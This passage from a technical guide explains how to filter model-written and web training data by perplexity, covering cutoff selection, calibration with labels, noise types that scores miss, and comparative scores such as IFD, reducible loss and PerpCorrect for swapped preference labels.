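The choice of measure may explain some of the disagreement with *When Less is More*. Ankner and colleagues also computed their models' perplexity on held-out text from the original datasets. Filtering the Pile worsened this perplexity from 7.83 to 8.51, even though task accuracy rose. Held-out perplexity is better when the kept set resembles the original dataset, and the middle of a ranking resembles it more than either end does. *When Less is More* might have favoured a different part of the range if its selections had been chosen by task accuracy.

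What a score means also depends on the scoring model's training data. Ankner and colleagues point out that an n-gram model trained on curated text, like the one in CCNet, measures how much a page differs from that text. Their own scoring model was trained on a random sample of the dataset it scored, which makes high perplexity closer to a measure of difficulty. It can therefore be right to reject the highest scores when using a model like CCNet's but keep them when using one like theirs. Just and colleagues found that the most predictable worked solutions were the best training data, but in their case the target model did the scoring and every solution already ended in the right answer.

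Setting the cutoff where the curve of scores starts to change steeply does not necessarily keep the most useful data. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) tested this approach with a two-sided filter that scores text by how common its tokens are, which takes less compute than perplexity. The curve bent sharply at points that left 82 percent of the data. Models of 1.5 billion parameters trained on that selection from Dolma were less accurate than models trained on the middle 50 percent, and a 25 percent selection was also clearly worse. The bend marks where scores become unusual, which indicates little about how useful the text is on either side.

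All of these experiments used web and library text that simple rules had already at least partly cleaned, so the highest-perplexity examples included less garbage than they would in a generator's raw output. Keeping the highest-perplexity half worked on the Pile, but that is no reason to do the same with an uncleaned synthetic set, where it would concentrate the garbled examples.

### Letting the amount of data set the rule

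Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, and the best part of the score range to keep may depend on how much data one keeps. Zhang and Gross proposed a rule for this in PPL-Factory (July 2026). When one keeps 60 to 90 percent of the data, the rule keeps the examples with the lowest scores, which removes only the hardest tail. When one keeps less, it moves towards the middle of the range, on the reasoning that easy examples teach the model little and the hardest may be noise. Below about 30 percent, it samples at random from a middle band that contains more examples than needed.

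For maths problems, the band holds 1.5 times the target number of examples when the target is 30 percent of the data, and twice the target number when it is 20 percent or less. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, has 7,473 training examples. To keep 30 percent, the rule draws 2,241 examples at random from a band of about 3,360. To keep 10 percent, it draws 747 from a band of about 1,490. The rule draws at random because a narrow slice of the ranking may contain many similar examples.

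Zhang and Gross express the trade-off between usefulness and coverage as a formula. Let P(s) be the share of the full set with score s, Q(s) the share of the kept set with that score, and u(s) the usefulness of such an example, meaning its benefit minus a penalty for noise. They choose Q to maximise

average of u(s) over the kept set − λ × KL(Q, P)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the kept set's distribution of scores departs from the full set's, and λ is the weight on avoiding that departure. The solution is

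Q(s) proportional to P(s) × exp( u(s) / λ )

Suppose a third of the examples are easy, a third medium and a third hard, and that medium examples have a usefulness of 1 and the others 0. Medium examples make up 96 percent of the kept set when λ = 0.25, 58 percent when λ = 1, and 39 percent when λ = 4, which is close to the third expected in a random sample. The formula shows why the best selection can lie between a strict cut and random choice, but it doesn't give the cutoff, because u and λ are unknown in practice. Zhang and Gross do not measure them, and arrived at their rule by trying several ways of selecting data.

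The two halves of the rule are based on different evidence. The preference for easy examples when selecting 60 to 90 percent of the data comes from models fine-tuned on Wikipedia text and judged by perplexity. The accuracy results for maths cover only selections of 30 percent or less. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K test problems that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solved after training on each selection. It solved 71.42 percent after training on all the data. The medium and high rules, from Ankner and colleagues, select the examples nearest the median perplexity and those with the highest perplexity, respectively.

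| Selection rule | 30% of the data | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 69.06 | 66.79 | 64.67 |
| Medium perplexity | 65.50 | 65.20 | 65.13 |
| High perplexity | 63.76 | 59.44 | 58.76 |
| PPL-Factory | 70.46 | 68.34 | 67.25 |

At 30 percent, both plain perplexity rules did worse than random choice, by 3.6 and 5.3 points. Either rule required scoring every example, yet produced a worse model than random selection, which requires no scoring. Zhang and Gross found a similar pattern when they ran the same comparison on GSM8K with three sizes of Llama model and three amounts of data. The medium rule beat random choice in three of the nine cases, and the high rule in one.

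PPL-Factory beat random choice in all nine comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.8 points. Its lead at 30 percent in the table is 1.4 points, or about 18 of the 1,319 test problems. A lead of this size is weak evidence because the results vary between experiments. In a separate comparison with the same model and 10 percent of the data, PPL-Factory reached 70.24 percent, three points above the figure in the table. That difference is larger than any of the nine leads over random choice, although the consistency of the leads counts in the method's favour.

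The advantage was clearer when data was scarce. With 1 percent of the training set, or 74 problems, the model scored 58.09 percent with random selection and 62.94 percent with PPL-Factory. It scored 57.49 percent without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on examples chosen by the high-perplexity rule lowered that to 56.33 percent.

PPL-Factory scores reasoning and answer separately and draws at random from the band, while the plain rules do neither, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributes. GSM8K is also a clean set, whereas in a noisy synthetic set a high-end cutoff must also remove bad examples. For a noisy set, a sensible approach is to remove the noisy tail first, using a cutoff calibrated as described below, and then start with random selection if the remaining set is still larger than the budget. A middle band is worth using only if it beats random selection on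 the task.

### Calibrating the cutoff

No cutoff carries over from one project to another, so the safest way to choose one is to test how candidate cutoffs affect the dataset being filtered. This takes a few hundred labels and some training runs.

1. Divide the ranking into tenths and draw 30 examples at random from each, which gives 300. Shuffle them and hide the scores, so that the person labeling them can't be influenced by the ranking. Label each one as garbled or off topic, fluent but wrong, or correct.

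2. Pick several cutoffs, such as the top 5, 10, 20 and 30 percent. For each, estimate the share of noisy examples that the filter catches, the share of correct examples that it loses, and the share of noise left in the kept set. To test a two-sided cut, do the same for the low end.

3. Train the target model on each kept set and on random selections of equal size, following steps 5 and 6 of the basic procedure.

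4. Choose the cutoff by accuracy on a validation set of real examples, and measure the final result on a test set that played no part in the choice. The best of several cutoffs will look slightly better than it is on the data used to pick it.

Suppose a generator has written 1,000 question-answer pairs, of which 80 are garbled, 120 are fluent but wrong, and 800 are correct. The invented numbers below show what the filter would reject at two cutoffs, compared with removing the same number of pairs at random.

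| Pairs rejected | Garbled | Fluent but wrong | Correct | Noise in the kept set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.0% |
| Top 10% by perplexity | 60 | 10 | 30 | 14.4% |
| Random 10% | 8 | 12 | 80 | 20.0% |
| Top 30% by perplexity | 76 | 34 | 190 | 12.9% |
| Random 30% | 24 | 36 | 240 | 20.0% |

Rejecting the top 10 percent is worthwhile because it removes 70 noisy pairs and only 30 correct ones, lowering noise from 20 percent to 14.4 percent. Extending the cut to the top 30 percent removes another 40 noisy pairs and 160 correct ones. Noise falls only to 12.9 percent, and the filter has now removed 24 percent of all the correct pairs. The extra cut removes four correct pairs for each noisy one, so it would help only if a noisy pair harms the target model far more than a correct one helps it.

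The table also shows why tightening the cutoff stops helping. The filter catches fewer of the fluent but wrong pairs than random removal would, 10 against 12 at the looser cutoff and 34 against 36 at the stricter one, so their share rises from 12 percent of the full set to slightly more in either kept set. All of the improvement comes from removing garbled text, and once most of that is gone, the filter can't find the noise that remains. If the labels show this pattern, a different check on the answers will help more than a stricter cutoff.

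Three hundred labels are enough to detect a difference this large but not a small one. If 21 of the 30 labeled examples from the top tenth are noisy, the best estimate is 70 percent, but the true share could plausibly be from about 52 to 83 percent. When two cutoffs look about equally good, it makes sense to label more examples between them, because the choice affects only those.

With enough labels, one can also search for the cutoff automatically. *Perplexed by Quality* (2022) did this for a filter that detects adult and harmful web pages. Its scoring model was an n-gram model trained on harmful text, so low perplexity indicated a bad page. The paper tested 100 cutoffs on a labeled validation set and compared them by macro F1. For one class, F1 combines the share of flagged items that belong to the class and the share of the class that the filter flags. Macro F1 averages this over both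 classes, which keeps the larger class from dominating. The researchers repeated the search after they enlarged the scoring model's training set and switched to new validation data.

In the example of 1,000 pairs, macro F1 is 0.69 at the top 10 percent and 0.63 at the top 30 percent, which favours the looser 10 percent cutoff. But macro F1 doesn't measure how much a noisy pair, or the loss of a correct one, harms the target model. Only the training runs in step 3 can measure that, and the best cutoff in those runs may differ from the one chosen using the labels alone.

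Training runs take most of the compute needed to set a cutoff, and using a smaller model can reduce it. Ankner and colleagues compared their selection rules only on one-billion-parameter models, then used the best rule for each dataset to train models three times the size. The larger models also beat their unfiltered counterparts, by 2.04 points on the Pile and 0.59 on Dolma. These results are encouraging, but the gain on Dolma was much smaller than the 1.51 points at the smaller scale, and a threefold difference in size is modest. It is safer to use the small model to eliminate poor cutoffs, then compare the best one or two with random removal on the target model.

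Whoever chooses the cutoff should record how they chose it. *SynthSentry* (2026), a tool for detecting model-written text in training data, treats a threshold as a policy decision about which data to admit. For every run, it saves the threshold, the calibration method, the exact versions of the scoring models, a fingerprint of the reference sample and the approver's role. The record for a perplexity filter should include the same details, along with which part of the example was scored and the results of the random-removal comparison. Without them, a later user of the dataset can't tell whether an old cutoff still applies to a new batch.

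## Errors the filter catches, errors it misses, and scores that compare two models

Whatever the cutoff, a perplexity filter removes only errors that make text hard to predict, as garbling usually does. It misses repetition, which makes text easier to predict, and fluent false statements and swapped labels, which barely change the score. Several methods try to catch these errors by comparing two perplexities.

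### What each kind of noise does to the score

Garbled text is the easiest error for the filter to catch. Suppose a scoring model gives every token of a 100-token answer a probability of 1/5, so the perplexity is 5. If a fault scrambles 20 of the tokens and their probabilities fall to 1/5000, the perplexity rises to about 20, and most cutoffs would reject the answer.

Perplexity is less reliable on text that hardly resembles writing. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* compared the web pages that only perplexity marked as extreme with those that only a token-frequency score marked. The perplexity group looked like normal sentences but were meaningless, while the frequency group were full of special characters and lists of nouns without sentence structure.

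Repetitive text gets a lower, and therefore better, perplexity score than good prose. Suppose a generator gets stuck in a loop and writes a 20-token sentence 20 times. If the first copy has a perplexity of 8 and the scoring model gives every later token a probability of 0.99, the perplexity of the whole text is 1.12. A filter that rejects only high scores would keep this text ahead of almost everything else in the set. A filter that also rejects very low scores would remove it, as would a simple rule that counts repeated phrases.

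A fluent false statement can differ from a true one by a single word, and the wrong word may be nearly as probable as the right one. In the table below, which uses invented probabilities, a scoring model treats each word as one token and the full stop as another. It assigns 0.1 to "The", 0.01 to "capital", 0.8 to "of", 0.02 to "Australia", 0.0005 to "Palau", 0.5 to "is" and 0.6 to the full stop.

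| Sentence | Probability of the city | Perplexity of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is Canberra. | 0.45 | 6.4 |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney. | 0.30 | 6.8 |
| The capital of Palau is Ngerulmud. | 0.05 | 15.0 |

The false sentence about Sydney scores only 6 percent worse than the true one about Canberra. Any cutoff strict enough to reject it would also reject the true sentence about Palau. Scoring only the city, given the words before it, widens the gap, with Canberra at 2.2 and Sydney at 3.3, but Palau's capital, Ngerulmud, then scores 20.

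Perplexity detects absurd falsehoods. In *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity* (2021), the claim "Washing hands prevents the spread of diseases" had a perplexity of 96.74 and "All dogs speak English fluently" had 328.23. But a generator rarely writes sentences like the one about dogs, because it picks words to which it gives high probability. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) uses the same fact to build hard tests of whether a model can tell true statements from false ones. It fills sentence templates with wrong values, computes each version's perplexity under the model being tested, and preferentially selects the false versions with the lowest perplexity.

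*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compared perplexity with accuracy in model-written texts on science topics. It measured accuracy with FactScore, the share of a text's individual claims that a reference source supports. Texts with low perplexity often had low FactScores, and vice versa. Some of the models were fine-tuned with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can learn from any single example. Their texts often had lower average perplexity than the ordinary model's, but the ordinary model had higher FactScores.

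Factual errors are common in synthetic text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a generator that learns how documents relate to one another and writes new ones for pretraining. An estimated 15.09 percent of its documents contained a factual error when it learned from the smaller of two collections, and 8.65 percent when it learned from the larger, compared with 1.81 percent of real documents.

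A swapped label can be even harder to detect. A wrong one-word label after a long film review barely changes the score of the whole example, just as a wrong final answer barely changes the score of a worked solution. Conditional perplexity catches the wrong label if it is computed on the label alone. It cannot catch a swap in preference data, where each example has a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, because swapping the marks changes neither the text of the responses nor their scores.

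### Perplexity against other quality scores

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang et al., 2024) compared seven filters on Common Crawl web pages already cleaned with simple rules. Each model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 28.8 billion tokens with the same recipe, so only the data differed. The score is the average accuracy on 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing gives 0.

| Filter | Score |
|---|---|
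| Simple rules only | 27.5 |
| Pages with the most important incoming links | 26.1 |
| Removal of pages with similar content | 27.1 |
| Classifier on text embeddings | 27.2 |
| Asking a language model whether the page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Low perplexity | 29.0 |
| Share of words among the model's likeliest choices | 29.2 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

Perplexity filtering improved on the simple rules by 1.5 points, and the fastText classifier improved on them by 2.7. fastText is a small program that classifies text by its words and word pairs. The researchers trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them random web pages and half examples of good text from a collection of instructions with answers and a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

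The classifier's lead may come more from those examples than from the type of score. The perplexity filter used a 154-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. In a separate test with larger models, the researchers gave the classifier conventional examples of good text, drawn from Wikipedia, books and linked web pages, and the score fell from 41.0 to 37.5. That 3.5-point drop is almost three times the classifier's 1.2-point lead over perplexity in the table. The two tests ran at different scales, and the researchers say they could not sufficiently explore the variation between runs. Still, a perplexity model trained on better reference text might have narrowed the gap.

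*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* makes a more basic objection. A language model learns to estimate probabilities for the kind of text it was trained on, so its estimates are least reliable on noise, which is where a filter needs them most. The paper's own filter, which scores text by token frequency, needs no language model. For a block of text, it computes

mean = average of log p(token)

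spread = standard deviation of p(token)

where p(token) is the token's share of all tokens in the corpus. Ordinary prose mixes frequent function words such as "the" and "is" with rarer content words in fairly steady proportions, so most blocks have similar values. The filter finds the median of each statistic and rejects the blocks that lie furthest from it.

The experiment started from 6.3 billion tokens of Dolma, the web-heavy corpus described earlier, and each filter kept about half. The perplexity filter used for comparison scored text with a 137-million-parameter model trained on part of the same corpus, and removed the text with the highest and lowest scores. The table shows how target models with 1.5 billion parameters performed on 20 benchmarks, with scores rescaled in the same way.

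| Kind of task | No filter | Perplexity | Token frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 5.52 | 9.98 | 9.53 |
| Common sense | 0.44 | 11.91 | 11.27 |
| Language understanding | 6.14 | 7.34 | 10.31 |
| Arithmetic, logic and similar problems | 13.22 | 7.91 | 11.13 |
| Reading comprehension | 3.59 | 3.96 | 3.79 |
| Average | 5.78 | 8.22 | 9.20 |

Perplexity filtering scored slightly higher on three of the five kinds of task, but the frequency filter had a higher average because of the other two. With a target model of 137 million parameters, the averages were 5.26 for perplexity and 6.65 for token frequency. On a corpus of code from GitHub, the larger models scored 11.21 and 12.03, respectively. Filtering Dolma by perplexity took 216 GPU-hours, including 160 to train the scoring model, while the frequency filter took 15 minutes on CPUs.

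The frequency filter ignores word order, so shuffling all the words in a block leaves both statistics unchanged, although any neural scoring model would reject the resulting nonsense. Its results also depend on the rest of the corpus. When the researchers added Chinese text equal to about 1 percent of the English corpus, the mean marked nearly all the Chinese text as extreme. Above 20 percent, it marked Chinese text no more often than chance would.

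Both experiments used web text. They show that perplexity is a mediocre measure of quality even for the kind of noise it detects best, and that scores that take less compute can match it. Neither experiment tested a generator's wrong answers. Replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney" would hardly change a text's token frequencies either.

### The response with and without its instruction

High perplexity can come from rare vocabulary, a difficult subject or an error, and a single score cannot distinguish these causes. Comparing two perplexities of the same text cancels whatever affects both equally. The comparison can be a ratio of perplexities or, equivalently, a difference of losses, since the loss is the logarithm of the perplexity.

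The instruction-following difficulty score (IFD) compares the response with and without the instruction:

IFD = PPL(response given instruction) / PPL(response alone)

It addresses a weakness of conditional perplexity, which unusual wording raises even when the response fits the instruction well. The invented numbers below show the difference.

| Response | Perplexity alone | Perplexity given the instruction | IFD |
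|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer in everyday words | 10 | 4 | 0.40 |
| Good answer in technical language | 60 | 24 | 0.40 |
| Fluent answer to some other question | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Relevant answer with one wrong fact | 10 | 4.2 | 0.42 |

A cutoff on conditional perplexity would reject the technical answer before the off-topic one. The ratio correctly ranks the off-topic answer as worse, because an instruction doesn't help predict an unrelated answer. However, the answer with the wrong fact still passes.

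*Superfiltering* (2024) uses the IFD score to select examples for fine-tuning. A small model such as GPT-2 gives most texts a much higher perplexity than a strong model does, but the IFD scores of weak and strong models agreed in scale and order. A small model can therefore do the scoring for a larger target model. GPT-4 rated models fine-tuned on the selected examples above models fine-tuned on the full set, across different base models, datasets and selection sizes. That comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the ranking from the effect of training on fewer examples.

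*Superfiltering* selects difficult examples, so it favours high ratios. In a noisy synthetic set, off-topic responses also cluster at the top of that ranking. A noise filter should reject examples with ratios close to or above 1 before any selection for difficulty.

### Models of good text and bad text

An n-gram model trained on good text may give a low perplexity to polite advertising, as Kim and colleagues found. Their remedy was a second n-gram model trained on bad text, so that a page which resembles spam loses points even if it also resembles a textbook. The combined score is

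score = 0.7 × z(perplexity under the good model) − 0.3 × z(perplexity under the bad model)

where z is the z-score, as before. Low scores are best. Suppose an advertisement and a textbook page both have a z-score of −0.5 under the good model. Under the bad model, the advertisement is very predictable, at −2, and the textbook page is not, at 1. The combined scores are 0.25 for the advertisement and −0.65 for the page.

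The researchers trained the bad model on a million Twitter posts and 776,142 spam messages. In the test on educational pages described earlier, the good model alone ranked 71 percent of those pages in its top 30 percent. A fastText classifier trained on the same good and bad text ranked 75 percent there, and the combined score ranked 82 percent there. The second model added $1.08 to the price of scoring the whole collection. However, the researchers did not train a language model on the filtered pages.

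The bad model's training text has to resemble the noise in the dataset. Training it on hate speech and profanity instead of spam and Twitter posts lowered the 82 percent to 73, probably because such language differs too much from ordinary web pages. For synthetic data, the natural training text would be the generator's rejected output, such as refusals, remarks about the task and broken formatting. But like any n-gram model, a bad model trained this way would miss wrong answers.

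### A small model and a large one

A ratio between models of different sizes can reject both repetitive and garbled text with a single cut. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *ScalingFilter*, score each document by

quality factor = PPL(small model) / PPL(large model)

and keep the documents with the highest values. Both models have the same design and training data. They find a repeated sentence easy and a string of random characters hopeless, so in both cases the ratio stays near 1. It rises when a document contains structure that the larger model can use and the smaller one cannot. The researchers support this with a scaling law, a formula for how loss falls as models grow. Earlier work on three versions of web data had found that larger models bring a bigger advantage when the data is better, and *ScalingFilter* applies that finding in reverse, to single documents.

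The experiment used about 125 billion tokens of web text. Each filter kept 70 percent of the text, and a 1.3-billion-parameter target model trained on 25 billion of the tokens it kept. The scoring models were two versions of GPT-2, with 124 million and 774 million parameters. The table gives average accuracy on seven tasks.

| Filter | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 48.18 |
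| Middle 70 percent by perplexity | 50.15 |
| Classifier | 50.65 |
| Ratio of small to large model | 51.27 |

The ratio beat plain perplexity by 1.12 points. When the researchers trained both scoring models on unfiltered Common Crawl instead, the ratio's average fell to 50.30, almost the same as plain perplexity's. So the advantage depends on the scoring models' training data as well as on comparing two models.

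The ratio could also help catch some factual errors, although *ScalingFilter* did not test this. Suppose the small model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.45 and "Sydney" 0.30, while the large model, which has learned the fact, gives them 0.90 and 0.05. The ratio for the city alone is 2.0 for the right answer and 0.17 for the wrong one. This works only for facts the large model has learned. The filter must also score the answer on its own, because the other words in the seven-token sentence would bring the two ratios much closer together.

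### Reducible loss

A target model benefits most from examples that it predicts badly now but could learn to predict. Reducible loss estimates this by subtracting the loss on the example under a second model, trained on separate clean data:

reducible loss = loss under the target model − loss under the clean-data model

If the clean-data model also assigns the example high perplexity, training on clean data did not help predict it, and the example is probably noise. The table covers garbled text, hard but learnable examples, and two other cases.

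| Example | Loss under target model | Loss under clean-data model | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled text | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Hard but learnable | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Already learned | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Plausible wrong answer | 1.2 | 3.0 | −1.8 |

Plain perplexity gives the first two rows the same score. In the last row, the wrong answer, "Sydney", has a probability of 0.30 under the target model and 0.05 under the clean-data model. If the clean data had nothing to do with capital cities, both models might give it 0.30, and the reducible loss would be 0. The same would happen with a correct answer on a subject the clean data does not cover.

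In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) derived the score by asking which example, if the model trained on it next, would most reduce the loss on held-out data. Answering this directly would mean training once for every candidate. But by Bayes' rule, an example helps to predict the held-out data to the extent that the held-out data helps to predict the example. The difference in the formula therefore measures how far the held-out data lowers the loss on each example. In the exact version, the second model would train on the held-out data and on everything the target model has seen. The researchers simplified this by training a small model on the held-out data alone.

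The method scores examples throughout training. At each step it draws a large batch, computes the target model's current loss on each example, subtracts the second model's stored loss, and trains on the examples with the largest differences. It therefore stops selecting examples once the target model has learned them, which a filter that runs only once cannot do.

On Clothing-1M, a million web photographs with unreliable labels, this method reached a given accuracy in 18 times fewer steps than training on random batches and finished 2 percent more accurate. In controlled tests, most of the examples selected for having the highest loss had corrupted labels. Five of the seven datasets contained images, and the other two were small text classification tasks. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) applied the idea to pretraining text, also using a small second model.

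The held-out data for Clothing-1M was a tenth of the same noisy set. That can work when errors are random, since a random error in one example doesn't help predict the errors in others. But a generator's errors are often systematic. If it regularly names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a second model trained on its output will learn to expect Sydney, and the wrong answers will look learnable. For synthetic data, the second model should train on examples that people have written or checked.

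### Epiplexity

A measure called epiplexity also assigns low values to both repetition and noise, and recent work uses it to choose training data. Formally, it is the size of the model that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data, within a fixed budget of computation. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, estimate it from a training run:

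epiplexity = sum over tokens of (loss when the model first saw the token − loss on that token under the final model)

Repetitive text adds little to epiplexity because its loss is low almost from the start, and random noise adds little because its loss never falls. Epiplexity closely resembles reducible loss, since both subtract the part of the loss that training cannot remove. But reducible loss estimates that part with a model trained on separate clean data, while epiplexity uses the same model after it has trained on the data being measured. A model can learn consistent errors, so a dataset full of them can have high epiplexity. Epiplexity therefore can't replace a reference model trained on clean data when the aim is to remove wrong answers.

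Su and colleagues use epiplexity to decide how much of a training mixture comes from each source, not to accept or reject single examples. They predict which source would add the most epiplexity and draw more text from it. With 1.3-billion-parameter models and three runs per method, average accuracy on ten tasks was 42.2 percent with the sources in their natural proportions, 42.8 percent with the best earlier selection method, and 43.3 percent with theirs. At 124 million parameters, their method and the earlier one scored about the same, at 39.5 and 39.4 percent.

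The researchers also trained a generator by rewarding it for text that lowers a second model's loss over the synthetic examples written so far. Training on this generator's text improved average performance on a set of language tasks more than training on text from the unrewarded generator. The reward is meant to keep the generator from writing trivial or unlearnable text in the first place.

### A fine-tuned model and its base

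Guan and colleagues' TuneShift-KD transfers a specialised skill from a fine-tuned model to a new one when the original training data is unavailable. It needs prompts that call on that skill, and it compares the fine-tuned model with its base model.

The process starts with five examples from the original data. GPT-4o writes 20 similar ones, and the method keeps only their prompts. Both the fine-tuned and the base model then answer each prompt, and the fine-tuned model computes the conditional perplexity of both answers. The method keeps a prompt, together with the fine-tuned model's answer, if

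PPL(fine-tuned model's answer) < 1.5 ≤ PPL(base model's answer)

A perplexity of 1.5 corresponds to an average probability of about two thirds per token. If both answers score below 1.5, the base model could already answer in a similar way, so the prompt doesn't show anything that fine-tuning added. If both score above 1.5, the fine-tuned model has low confidence in its own answer. The kept examples join the pool from which GPT-4o draws the next five examples to imitate, and this repeats until the synthetic set is as large as the original.

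Guan and colleagues tested each half of the rule by training target models on sets selected in other ways. The table shows accuracy on maths problems (GSM8K) and short Python programs (MBPP). The smaller model named in each row is the fine-tuned source.

| Task and models | Before training | No filter | Both answers below 1.5 | Both above 1.5 | TuneShift-KD rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma 2B to 7B | 40.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 | 35.4 | 44.8 |
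| GSM8K, Llama 2 7B to 13B | 27.9 | 27.8 | 28.4 | 26.9 | 30.1 |
| MBPP, Gemma 2B to 7B | 37.8 | 35.8 | 39.5 | 34.4 | 51.2 |
| MBPP, Llama 2 7B to 13B | 36.9 | 29.4 | 37.4 | 30.2 | 40.2 |

These results are the section's clearest evidence for filtering synthetic data by perplexity. Training on the unfiltered set never improved the target model and usually made it worse, while the rule raised accuracy in every row. A filter that used only the fine-tuned model's answer would have kept the examples in both the third and last columns, although those in the third brought little gain.

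The rule measures confidence and change without checking whether answers are correct. The fine-tuned Gemma 2B solved only 15.2 percent of GSM8K problems, yet training on its filtered answers raised the 7B model's accuracy by 4.8 points. Either the rule favoured problems that the small model could solve, or the larger model learned something useful from the form of the solutions. The accuracy figures alone don't show which explanation is right.

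An earlier method, Trans-LoRA, trains a separate classifier to recognise prompts like those in the original data. TuneShift-KD's gains were larger in all six comparisons, but only by 0.4 to 1.4 points, and the Trans-LoRA figures come from its own paper because its full code was not available to rerun. TuneShift-KD's filtering rule also seems to tolerate an imperfect comparison model. When an unrelated general model replaced the true base, the gain on GSM8K fell from 4.8 to 3.8 points, and the gain on MBPP barely changed.

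### Swapped preference labels

Since swapping the labels in a preference pair leaves both texts unchanged, a filter can detect the swap only by comparing the two responses. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, use the difference

PPLDiff = log PPL(prompt and chosen response) − log PPL(prompt and rejected response)

In a correctly labeled pair, the chosen response should be more predictable than the rejected one, which makes PPLDiff negative. If the chosen response has a perplexity of 8 and the rejected one 12, PPLDiff is −0.41. Swapping the labels makes it +0.41, so a high value suggests that the labels were swapped. The paper reverses this direction when it describes its last step, but its formula and the rest of its argument are consistent with the direction given here.

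The difference carries no useful signal under a model that has not yet learned people's preferences. When Kong and colleagues computed it with such a model, the values for correct and swapped pairs formed one bell curve centred on zero. Their method, PerpCorrect, first has to teach a model the preferences:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on about 50 pairs with verified labels, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

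2. Compute PPLDiff for every pair in the noisy set and fit two bell curves to the values, one for correct pairs and one for swapped pairs.

3. Add the pairs with the most extreme values to the verified ones, after flipping the labels of those at the high end, and fine-tune again. Repeat this for several rounds, which pulls the two curves apart.

4. Flip the labels of all pairs above the point where the curves cross. The overlap between the curves estimates how many labels are still wrong, so the method uses the round with the smallest overlap.

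This corrects noisy examples instead of removing them, so the dataset keeps its size. Kong and colleagues tested it on Golden HH, a set of 12,066 training pairs, after randomly swapping some of the labels. The table shows how often responses from a Llama 2 7B model trained on each version beat the preferred responses in a test set. Robust DPO is an existing method that adjusts the training loss for an estimated error rate.

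| Labels swapped | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO | PerpCorrect, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.53 | 96.65 | 97.51 |
| 20% | 82.62 | 95.22 | 96.24 |
| 30% | 68.50 | 93.90 | 95.53 |
| 40% | 53.15 | 90.45 | 94.92 |

PerpCorrect does much better than ordinary DPO at every error rate, but robust DPO is nearly as good until 40 percent of the labels are wrong. On OASST1, a harder set, PerpCorrect had a clearer lead. With the smaller model phi-2 and 40 percent of labels swapped, it scored 68.49, compared with 52.42 for ordinary DPO and 45.20 for robust DPO. On Golden HH at the same error rate, PerpCorrect's score rose from 81.40 with 10 verified pairs to 94.21 with 30 and 96.04 with 200. Most of the compute goes into fine-tuning the scoring model again in each round and rescoring the whole dataset.

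Real preference data may well contain this much noise. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite reports that more than 25 percent of the labels in the HH-RLHF set are wrong, and *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* puts the error rate in real datasets at up to 40 percent. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that 10 more points of noise lowered performance by less than 10 points when the error rate was below 30 percent, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when the rate was above 40 percent. Correction is therefore most valuable for the noisiest datasets, which fits the pattern in the table.

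PerpCorrect was tested on randomly swapped labels, but people are more likely to err when two responses are almost equally good. PPLDiff is probably near zero for these pairs, which gives the method the least evidence for deciding whether a label is wrong. Im and Li's analysis suggests that similar responses also make training harder. With enough examples, training tolerates many swapped labels if preferred and rejected responses are easy to tell apart, but it needs far more data if they are not.

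*PLC-DPO* (2026) sorts response pairs into correct, swapped and tied, according to how much more strongly the model in training favours the chosen response than a fixed reference model does. The tied category is for close calls, some of which would become new errors if every pair had to be kept or flipped.

Nobody can yet measure directly how many real labels such methods correct. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of cleaning methods for preference data, notes that there is no ground truth for which label is right, so it evaluates each method by the model trained on the cleaned data. It suggests building a set with partly verified labels. A team that uses PerpCorrect already has to verify some pairs. If it verified another hundred and withheld them from the method, it could directly, if roughly, count how many labels the method flips correctly and how many it makes wrong.

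## Correct examples that the filter removes, and how to find them

Every cutoff that removes noisy examples also removes some correct ones. In the invented set of 1,000 question-answer pairs, rejecting the 30 percent with the highest perplexity removed 190 of the 800 correct pairs. If those 190 resemble the 610 that remain, the target model loses little, but the correct examples that a perplexity filter removes are rarely that representative.

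### Why a correct example gets a bad score

Some correct examples get high perplexity because they are hard, such as a maths solution that opens with an unusual substitution instead of the textbook method. (Round-trip checks also tend to reject hard questions.) Others are rare in topic or style, such as a question about beekeeping law or an answer in Scots. Examples can also get high perplexity because they state a fact that the scoring model has not learned. For example, the true sentence about Palau's capital had higher perplexity than a false one about Australia's.

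Generators also get rare facts wrong. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the right token for a rare fact often has such a low probability that standard sampling methods exclude it, so the model writes a more common but wrong answer. Suppose a generator answers the question about Palau's capital ten times, writing "Koror", the country's largest town, nine times and "Ngerulmud" once. A scoring model with similar knowledge might give Koror a probability of 0.5 and Ngerulmud 0.05, which gives perplexities of 2 and 20. Any cutoff between those values rejects the only correct example and keeps the nine wrong ones.

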